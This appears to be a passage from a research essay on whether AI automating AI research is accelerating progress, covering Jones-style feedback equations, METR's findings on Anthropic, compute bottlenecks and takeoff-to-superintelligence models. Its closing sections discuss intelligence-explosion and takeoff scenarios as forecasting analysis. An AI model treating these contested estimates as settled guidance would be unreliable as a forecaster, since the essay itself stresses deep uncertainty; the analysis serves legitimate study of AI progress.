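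The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with OpenAI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first and whose rate of improvement roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents, which were still too weak. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by a similar factor, so large-scale reinforcement learning may have caused both speedups, reaching Anthropic a year after OpenAI.

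This would explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it counts other developers, because those developers' earlier progress already includes OpenAI's acceleration. METR agrees that other factors helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main reason the fast pace continues. That may be right, but Anthropic redacted the evidence for it. The catch-up theory also has an implication for forecasts, because anyone who doubts that AI's labour caused the faster progress has to conclude that progress has become easier to make (Davidson, 2026, *Updates from METR report*).

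OpenAI's data offer a partial test of whether AI has doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, since a rival with nearly as good models should see a similar speedup. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, shows no such speedup. Researchers' use of agents rose about tenfold from July and their code output rose about eightfold over the period charted, but the number of experiments per researcher almost stopped growing. This is evidence against using tokens or lines of code to measure research. It is weaker evidence that progress hasn't sped up, since agents might choose and design experiments better without running more of them. OpenAI's pre-training has also improved much faster this year, although the cause is unknown.

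The next year of scores should help show which explanation is right. If AI labour is now the main cause of progress and each model adds more of it than the last, Anthropic's curve should keep getting steeper. If Anthropic was only late to a method that OpenAI already had, the curve should stay at its new slope or flatten as that method's gains run out. A constant slope would fit either explanation, because growing help from AI could be offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

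## How strong must the feedback be for progress to keep accelerating?

AI's growing help with research speeds up progress, while the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Economists had an equation for how research gets harder long before AI did any research, and adding AI's help to that equation shows how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating.

### The Jones equation

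The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain economic growth. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because people working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times as much labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. It had the same role in the compute forecast by Whitfill and colleagues, which used experiments in place of researchers.

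An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. The elasticity of dA/dt to A is 1 − β. Suppose it is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays fixed. Once efficiency has quadrupled, researchers add twice as much to it each year as they did at the start, but the base is four times as large, so percentage growth has halved. If the elasticity is 1, growth is exponential. Above 1, percentage growth keeps rising even without more researchers, which is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by self-sustaining acceleration.

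In the table, efficiency starts at 1 and initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year.

| Elasticity | After 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | Growth rate at year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 | 33% |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 55 | 100% |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 | 3,125 | 500% |

With an elasticity of 1.2, the formula reaches infinity at year five. But after the first year, the highest and lowest cases differ by only about a third. Published estimates of efficiency differ by far more than that, so a year of data would be little help in telling which case is right.

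Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, so some limit outside the formula must slow growth before year five. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a fixed date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows. If dA/dt is proportional to A × log A, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but A is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of AI researchers grew. The usual equation excludes this case because it allows only powers of A.

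### Adding AI to the research staff

In Jones's equation, a fixed staff facing ever harder ideas can't keep up even exponential growth. AI changes this because better algorithms also add research labour. If a new method halves the compute an AI system needs, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore replaces L with research compute multiplied by A. If compute stays fixed, the equation becomes

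dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ)

The exponent is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. For example, it is 1.1 when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5. This version assumes that AI can already do research as well as people, and that better algorithms add more workers but don't make the workers smarter.

Cunningham and colleagues allow for AI that does only part of the work. In their model, efficiency raises capability, and capability speeds up the search for better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

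direct elasticity + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → research) > 1

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.5, as in the first row of the table, and a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 2%. If each 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the feedback loop adds 0.6, the total is 1.1, and progress keeps accelerating. If each 1% gain speeds up research by only 0.2%, the loop adds 0.4, the total is 0.9, and the acceleration dies out.

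To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ/β in Jones's notation, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. Multiplying all three factors gives the loop's strength relative to the threshold, so a loop with a strength of 0.5 would have to be twice as strong to sustain itself.

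### How fast do ideas get harder to find?

Steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has taken ever more research. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, as evidence that the direct elasticity in these industries is well below 1. Historical estimates for software and AI algorithms, by Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) and by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), are also below 1 before counting any help from AI.

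These findings only show that a fixed human staff would slow down. They don't refute an intelligence explosion, as is sometimes claimed, because progress can still accelerate if the AI workforce grows fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Whether it does depends on the return to research. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, researchers can estimate the return by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. A company that doubles its effort every year to keep efficiency doubling every year has a return of 1. If it had to quadruple its effort every year, the return would be 0.5.

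The assumption of steady growth is the weak point, since reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the economic models probably have the wrong form. Jones wrote his equation for economies whose research inputs grow by a few per cent a year. AI companies roughly triple their research inputs each year, and fully automated research would be even less like anything economists have observed.

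### The 15% threshold and the 9% estimate

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers on two of the three factors. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which makes the return to research 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the ECI. The condition is then

1 × (gain in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

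so each point must raise research effort by at least 15%. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at 15% a point those 4.5 points double research effort. With a return of 1, the threshold therefore means that every doubling of efficiency must give the company AI good enough to double its research effort again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching between them made its research 15% more productive.

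The actual gain per point is the least certain part of the calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift. Spread over 16 points, that is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. At that rate, the feedback loop has 56% of the strength needed for progress to keep accelerating.

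Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because staff overestimate their own uplift and labour is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of one third, the second reason alone lowers the figure to about 3% a point, because a fourfold labour uplift then raises total research effort only 1.6-fold.

But 9% is also an average over the whole period. If the gain per point had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the gain is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of its authors call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

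### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, uses the same model but is much more sceptical. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If the threshold is 15%, his range means each ECI point raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. The paper's headline figures imply a gap of less than a factor of two.

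Both gaps are compatible with the paper's data. Cunningham and colleagues give a second way to estimate the missing factor. If a company has divided its research budget so that moving money between inputs would gain it nothing, each input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which effort would rise with 1% more output from that input. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running models imply that one ECI point is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. If running AI researchers takes 10% of the research budget, each point raises effort by 1.5% to 3%, the same gain that Naam's range implies.

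No company publishes the share of its research compute that AI agents use, so 10% is only an illustration. The share is clearly rising, though. OpenAI reported in July that the share used by its internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If one point is worth 30% more AI researchers, the loop becomes self-sustaining once they use just over half of the research budget. If it is worth only 15% more, the loop falls slightly short of sustaining itself even when they use the whole budget. The trade-off between better models and more copies therefore matters as much as how widely researchers use agents, and estimates of that trade-off date from 2023.

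### What the evidence since September changes

METR's November finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, doesn't prove that Naam and the paper were too cautious, because a loop below the threshold also speeds up progress. If the loop returns a fraction s of every gain, an initial gain of 1 grows to 1 + s + s² + ... = 1 / (1 − s). Progress settles at a higher speed and stops accelerating. The boost is larger if training compute keeps growing, because compute also makes the AI researchers more capable. The table gives the eventual speed-up in algorithmic progress under the paper's assumptions, with human staff and research compute still tripling every year.

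| Gain in effort per ECI point | Loop strength | Speed-up, training compute flat | Speed-up, training compute growing fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (ten times too weak) | 0.1 | 1.1× | 1.3× |
| 3% (five times too weak) | 0.2 | 1.25× | 1.6× |
| 9% | 0.56 | 2.3× | 4.1× |
| 15% | 1 | no limit | no limit |

If AI caused most of the doubling at Anthropic, algorithms there are now improving about 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as before. Under Naam's range, a lasting speed-up would be at most 1.6 times, so METR's finding fits the paper's 9% much better than his 1.5% to 3%. He could still be right if Anthropic mainly caught up with OpenAI. The speed-up could also be temporary. A company that gives agents to all its researchers at once gets a one-time jump in research effort, and progress slows again as new ideas get harder to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR has seen no strong diminishing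 returns so far, but such a slowdown might take more than a year to appear.

The threshold has probably fallen. The paper uses the older estimate that efficiency triples each year. A later estimate, based on benchmarks, is sixfold a year, or about twelvefold if outsiders have overestimated recent training compute fourfold. Faster efficiency growth from the same effort means a higher return to research. But effort may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, now that agents do so much of the work.

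| Growth in efficiency per year | Threshold if effort triples each year | Threshold if effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15% | 23% |
| 6× | 9% | 14% |
| 12× | 7% | 10% |

The estimate of 9% a point is above the threshold in some cells of this table and below it in others, so the paper's conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on inputs that nobody outside the companies knows well. Naam's conclusion is less sensitive to these inputs, because a gain of 1.5% to 3% falls short in every cell, although in the most favourable one it does so by a factor of only two to five.

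There is little sign yet that each point of capability is becoming more valuable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes a chart of Anthropic's in-house index, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 140.5 and Mythos Preview about 161. A fourfold uplift over those 20 points is about 7% a point, compounded. The paper also puts Anthropic's recent pace at 28.8 points a year, up from 15.5. If that pace continued, the company's best models gained another 16 points by late October. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift, up from fourfold, would then mean that those 16 points were worth slightly under 6% each. The rapid growth in uplift therefore accompanied a rapid growth in capability. Both uplift figures are rough, and the comparison can't exclude a modest rise in the value of each point.

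OpenAI's November data show why capability might bring only limited gains in research effort. Its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, but they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The heaviest users among its researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on agents. This suggests that OpenAI values the work highly, though a lot of the spending may be waste while researchers learn what agents are good for. Naam takes the gap between agents' performance on real tasks and on benchmarks as further support for his case.

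### Feedback through revenue

All these calculations treat compute as an outside input. But better models also earn more money, which buys more chips, which make better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their condition, which makes it considerably easier to meet. The 9% estimate gives a feedback strength of 0.56. With that estimate, and if compute makes up two thirds of research spending, each ECI point would need to raise a company's compute budget by only about 4% for the total feedback to exceed 1. On Naam's figures, each point would need to raise the budget by 7% to 8%.

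Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If models improved by 28.8 points in that year, revenue grew by almost 9% for each point. Better models probably caused only part of this growth, since some of it probably came from customers adopting abilities that Claude already had. Turning revenue into computing power also takes time, because construction is slow and chip production is limited. Revenue could therefore sustain an acceleration over several years, but it is unlikely to drive one within months.

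### Fast progress and self-amplification

Speed alone is a poor test of whether the loop has crossed the threshold. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why with a number modelled on the reproduction number of an epidemic, which measures how many people each patient infects. For a single developer, it is

R = χ × a / σ

The term a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and training to reach the next model. σ is how much harder the same gain makes further progress. Each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1. Burtsev derived this threshold independently, and it is closely related to that of Cunningham and colleagues.

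Suppose a step forward could make research 10% more productive, 60% of that benefit survives, and the step makes the next gains 8% harder to achieve. R is then 0.75. If the company checked and used its agents' work better, so that 90% of the benefit survived, R would rise to about 1.13 without any change in the agents' ability. Even a fully autonomous system has a low χ if its results keep failing their tests.

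If the company with an R of 0.75 doubles its compute and takes twice as many steps a year, its models improve twice as fast. R stays the same, though, because the extra compute produces ideas faster but also uses them up faster. Each step still returns only three quarters of what is needed to sustain the pace. A steep capability curve may therefore reflect only heavy spending.

A loop can also cross the threshold without any visible change, so the opposite mistake is just as easy. Burtsev includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research, which is roughly the time needed to build the next model. With an R of 1.1, a delay of six months and research getting harder at a rate of 50% a year, an extra gain grows by only about 4% a year, which no benchmark could detect. More compute would speed up this growth, but even unlimited compute could not push it past 21% a year unless the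 company also shortened the delay. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that if each trip round the loop takes some fixed minimum time, capability can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is.

To find out whether progress is amplifying itself, researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models helps build the next and how much harder the work has become. METR's index scores can't separate the two, and companies keep secret the internal measures that might do so.

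Progress could cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Burtsev models a research approach in which capability, x, has a limit of 1 and σ = 2 / (1 − x). He places AGI at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. If the surviving benefit, χ × a, stays at 5, R starts at 2.5 and falls to 1.25 at AGI. It drops below 1 once x passes 0.6, so self-amplification ends well before superintelligence, although slower progress continues. These numbers are invented, and a new kind of architecture could raise the limit and restart the acceleration.

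## Could compute, data or human judgement hold the acceleration back?

A feedback loop can weaken even when plenty of good ideas remain, because research takes several inputs and AI multiplies only some of them. A company might run a million coding agents, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments, and a three-month training run would still take three months. Cunningham and colleagues list five inputs that could run short: human labour, data, compute for experiments, compute for training, and compute for running the AI researchers. A shortage matters less if the company can use more of another input instead.

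### Can researchers replace compute?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. When σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a lack of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and adding more of only one soon stops helping, just as extra cooks soon stop helping in a kitchen with one oven.

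If labour L and experiment compute K have equal weight, the standard formula is

research output = (½ K^s + ½ L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) / σ

At σ = 1 this becomes √(K × L), the Cobb–Douglas function that Cotra used to estimate labour uplift at Anthropic. The table keeps compute fixed and multiplies labour.

| σ | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 | Labour ×1,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
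| 0.5 | 1.82× | 1.98× | 1.998× | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no limit |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 1, a hundredfold rise in labour with compute fixed gives ten times the output. If σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts σ at 0.83 and calculates that even unlimited superintelligent labour would then speed up software progress about thirtyfold. That limit rules out infinite growth, but a third of it, a tenfold speed-up, would still fit ten years of software progress into one.

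We can learn little from past hiring about which row is right. Doubling the staff while compute stays fixed raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5, 41% if it is 1 and 46% if it is 2, and no company can measure its research output precisely enough to tell these apart.

Whether progress can keep accelerating on fixed compute also depends on σ, as Whitfill and Wu show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They add σ to Jones's equation and assume AI that can do everything a human researcher does. In the earlier example, where λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent on efficiency is 1.1 if σ is above 1, and progress keeps accelerating. If σ is exactly 1 and the weights are equal, the exponent is 0.8. If σ is below 1, the exponent eventually falls to 0.5, the same as with no AI labour.

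### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from 27 observations of spending at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with each observation covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This simple reading gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes.

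A second version of the estimate counts research compute in experiments close in size to the best current models, instead of in operations, on the theory that researchers need experiments of that size. This gives a σ of −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

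The same records can support both answers. Imagine a company whose staff and wages stay constant while the price of an operation halves, its largest training run grows tenfold, and it uses ten times as much compute for research. If we measure compute in operations, it got cheaper and the company bought ten times as much, so the company seems to have substituted compute for labour. If we measure it in frontier-sized experiments, the price rose fivefold and the company still bought the same number, so it seems unable to replace experiments with labour.

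Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The simple one has better data, but if it were correct, taking the size of training runs into account should not have changed the result. The other depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which they could not observe. They assumed it was one third for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, that assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show how companies respond when experiments become more expensive. The one-third figure is also doubtful, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went on final training runs.

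Anthropic's recent pace allows a rough check on σ. If AI caused most of the doubling that METR measured, Anthropic's algorithms are improving 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as before. With equal weights on compute and labour, and no extra compute, that is impossible if σ is 0.5, because progress could at most double in speed. If σ is 0.6, researchers would have to be working 13 to 40 times as fast, compared with five to six times if σ is 1. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. Very low values of σ therefore look unlikely, unless Anthropic's experiment compute also started growing faster.

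### Getting more from each experiment

The usual reply to the compute objection is that better researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each. For example, suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments a month, of which ten succeed. A thousand more ideas of the same quality would add nothing, but agents that could recognise the good ideas in advance might raise the successes to 20 or 30 on the same chips. The success rate can't rise more than tenfold, because all 100 experiments would then be succeeding, though each success could also become more valuable.

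Better researchers might also learn more from small tests. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier size reliably predicts the full-size result, researchers can run a thousand tests with the compute for one frontier run. In Whitfill and Wu's frontier version, this ratio doesn't affect the conclusion as long as it stays constant. Compute would be less of a bottleneck if AI became better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

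Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, and they also reduce the compute needed for each experiment on a model of a given ability. Research labour and the number of experiments then grow together, so it no longer matters whether one can replace the other. But if researchers always need to experiment on models close to their best one, each experiment needs more compute as the models grow, and this gain disappears. The dispute is therefore largely about how much researchers could keep learning from small models as their best ones improved.

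Algorithms whose benefits depend on scale make that harder. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and efficiency. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further does nothing. They also offer the counterargument that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their companies kept scaling up, and might have looked for different ones if compute had been fixed.

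Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues that experiments are the best way to improve the evidence on how much a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, would speed up progress. A company could, for example, give its research teams random amounts of labour and compute. Because that would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead, or asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. The survey would be cheap, but a doubling is too small a change to distinguish between the rows of the table.

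### Research taste and the tasks left to people

Choosing good experiments takes what researchers call taste, a sense of which questions are worth asking and when to give up on an approach. Evidence about AI's taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both its taste and its execution.

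Salvaggio describes a more demanding test from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had agents investigate them from scratch. The people who wrote the papers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they made poor use of feedback and kept trying approaches that had obviously failed. Anthropic got a more favourable result when it compared Claude's suggestions with the choices of researchers who had taken a wrong turn, but suggesting the next step in somebody else's project is probably easier than choosing the project.

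People could remain a bottleneck even if AI did most of the work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do. As AI takes over tasks, the human staff concentrate on the rest. If h is the share of tasks that still need a human, then even with unlimited AI labour

research output ≤ (1 / h)^(1 / (1 − σ)) × output of the human staff alone

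Here σ measures how well one task can make up for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. The ceiling is about sixfold when half the tasks need a human and about 370-fold when a tenth do. Progress could therefore accelerate a great deal even if a few tasks still needed a human, but it could keep accelerating only if the ceiling kept rising.

In this model, self-sustaining acceleration has two requirements. AI must take over human tasks fast enough, or people become the bottleneck. The research each chip can do must also rise fast enough, or the company spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli expresses both as returns that must exceed 1, and estimates 3.45 for taking over tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Both returns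 exceeded 1 in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

On these figures, human judgement is the lesser problem, but the estimate for taking over tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people. Deciding what to study might take an expert an hour and still be beyond an AI that can complete software tasks that take people a day. The model behind the 49% also leaves out training and experiment compute, so it doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

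### Training time and real-world feedback

Extra labour does little to shorten a training run. A company can stop a run early, but a run that lasts a tenth as long on the same chips uses a tenth of the compute. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of how the ECI responds to compute implies that this would lower the model's score by about 15 points, or roughly six months of progress at Anthropic's recent pace. Companies can avoid some of the wait by improving a finished model with better tools or more reinforcement learning.

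Feedback from the real world can take even longer. Researchers can measure a model's loss as it trains, but they only find out whether it helps people get more done once people use it. Lambert stresses in Interconnects that loss and usefulness often differ, and that nobody knows whether further falls in loss will be economically valuable. Some delay is unavoidable on long projects, since it may take a year to learn whether an agent's plan for the year was any good.

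Scarce data could also slow the loop. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Patel and Han later found much the same in their experiments. Better filtering of web text looks like a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning should be easier to multiply because AI can help design them, though mainly in fields where a program can check the answers.

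### Lossy self-improvement

Lambert calls the combined effect of these frictions "lossy self-improvement". In March 2026, he predicted that progress would be rapid for a year or more but would look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

Part of Lambert's case is that large numbers of agents are hard to coordinate. A researcher who used to write code by hand gains a lot from supervising three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of one model tend to come up with similar solutions. He cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design which implies that if a tenth of a job can't be divided among processors, adding more processors can't make the whole job more than ten times faster. Company politics adds a smaller loss, since executives will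 still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute.

Jones's equation already allows for duplicated work through λ, and Lambert in effect predicts that λ will fall as agents multiply. This is a stronger argument against running more copies of a model than against building a smarter one, which might have ideas that all the copies would miss.

Events since March only partly support him. At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents rose about tenfold while the number of experiments per researcher almost stopped growing, which looks like the kind of loss he describes. But if AI has caused most of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, friction has not prevented a large acceleration so far.

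### Narrow skill and broad capability

The feedback loop needs only the ability to find better ways to build models. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability and distinguish it from the broad capabilities that make AI useful across the economy. If only the narrow kind feeds the loop, AI could keep getting better at improving benchmark scores without a similar acceleration in anything else.

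Their condition for broad capabilities to accelerate adds a term for how the benefit of each efficiency gain changes over time. Suppose the loop has a total elasticity of 1.1, so algorithms keep improving faster. If each 1% rise in efficiency makes the next gain 0.2% less useful for broad capabilities, the total for broad capabilities is 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, so their growth slows even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

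A similar problem can arise within AI research. Suppose a training run spends half its compute on each of two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute to 55%, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a thousand times as efficient brings the gain to just under twofold. Some improvements also have a limit. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of their peak speed, perfecting it can only double the speed.

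Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth to come in spurts. They cite an "apple-picking" model of research by Cunningham and Manish Shetty, in which AI can pick any apple up to a certain height. A large number of agents would quickly strip the lower branches, and progress would then slow until a more capable AI could reach higher. The first gains would probably come in work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster. New network designs would take longer because they need more resources to test.

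When Lambert was a doctoral student, from 2017 to 2022, enthusiasts expected "AutoML", software that searches for better network designs and settings, to automate much of the field, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did. But he thinks agents that are good at raising one score will find it much harder to make many improvements work together, as the best researchers do. In post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, he estimates that over 90% of the difficulty lies in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities.

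Cunningham and colleagues point out, however, that a system searching for higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning after its release. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

### Bottlenecks at Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR looked for these limits when it assessed Anthropic and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against compute or human judgement stopping the acceleration soon. It is much weaker evidence that software progress could keep accelerating without more chips, because Anthropic's compute is growing fast.

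Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of a blog post, argues that growth in R&D compute explains part of the acceleration METR credited to AI. According to Barlark, METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but not growth in R&D compute. One researcher told METR that staff were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". The post assumes that progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, a company that can buy compute at a constant price should use ten times as much of it, and the extra compute would get 45% of the credit. On that basis, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's 80% to 44%.

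The assumption of a constant price is doubtful, as the post concedes, because Anthropic has to buy scarce chips or divert them from training and customers. But for AI to account for the full 80%, the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling. If R&D compute did grow much faster than before, Anthropic's recent pace no longer rules out an elasticity of substitution as low as 0.5.

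The public can't settle this because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the individual bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz notes. METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, but readers can't see which inputs it examined or how close each was to running short. They have METR's well-informed outside judgement about one company over 12 months, which is better evidence than the company's own assurance but weaker than a measurement of σ would be.

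## How long would it take to go from automated research to superintelligence?

Superintelligence here means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. How long an automated research team would need to build it depends on how fast AI is improving at the start, whether each doubling takes more or less time than the one before, and how many doublings are needed. Forecasters' estimates range from a few months to more than five years.

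### Sudden and continuous takeoff

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that takeoff would be very fast. He asked how much more intelligent a mind becomes by using its intelligence to improve itself. Part of his evidence was human evolution. A human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but people can do vastly more, so fairly small changes in design may bring very large gains. This is weaker evidence about how long such gains would take, because evolution needed millions of years and an AI company has to run experiments.

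Christiano argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that takeoff would be continuous. Before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, he reasoned, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and companies will use it. Progress would then speed up gradually, without a single invention setting it off.

Christiano called this "slow" takeoff, but only by the test described earlier, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. A continuous takeoff can still be very fast. Suppose output doubles in four years, then in two years, one year, six months and three months. This growth has no sudden jump and counts as slow on his test, yet output grows 16-fold in the three years and nine months after the first doubling.

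So far, events look more like what Christiano described. AI that can do only part of the research already seems to be speeding up the rest. But we can't infer from a gradual start how fast progress would be once AI does all of the research.

### Models that start from compute

Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, also called the Full Takeoff Model, and Epoch AI's GATE model quantify the argument. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, summarises how they work. Both estimate how much training compute AGI would need through a comparison with the human brain. They divide software and hardware research into many tasks, and estimate how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20% of them. As AI takes over tasks, research speeds up and software improves, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more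 tasks. Ideas also get harder to find as research progresses, as in Jones's equation.

The length of the transition to full automation depends largely on the gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation, which nobody has measured. If effective compute at the frontier grows about 26-fold a year, as estimated earlier, a 10,000-fold gap would take 2.8 years to cross and a 100-fold gap 1.4 years, before counting any speed-up from AI.

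With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. With newer data, it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s, while GATE's median settings give 2034. The biggest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's 2020 forecast used a similar method, and a comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, who found that she and Davidson had come close on spending and chip prices. But they expected algorithmic efficiency to grow 30% a year, doubling every two and a half years, and it grew 200% a year, doubling every seven or eight months.

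Both models also simulate what happens after AI takes over all research, but according to the AI Futures Project, neither model's creators claim that it does this well. The models are therefore more useful for estimating when full automation might come than how long takeoff would last.

### Takeoff through software alone

Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) focuses on the later period and examines whether software progress could keep accelerating without extra compute. Its main evidence is the rate at which the compute needed for the same AI performance has fallen. Davidson and Houlden adjust this rate upward because better algorithms also improve the performance AI can get from the same compute.

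Even self-sustaining acceleration can be gradual. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6, β at 0.5 and fully automated research, each doubling of efficiency takes 93% as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings take 45 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace.

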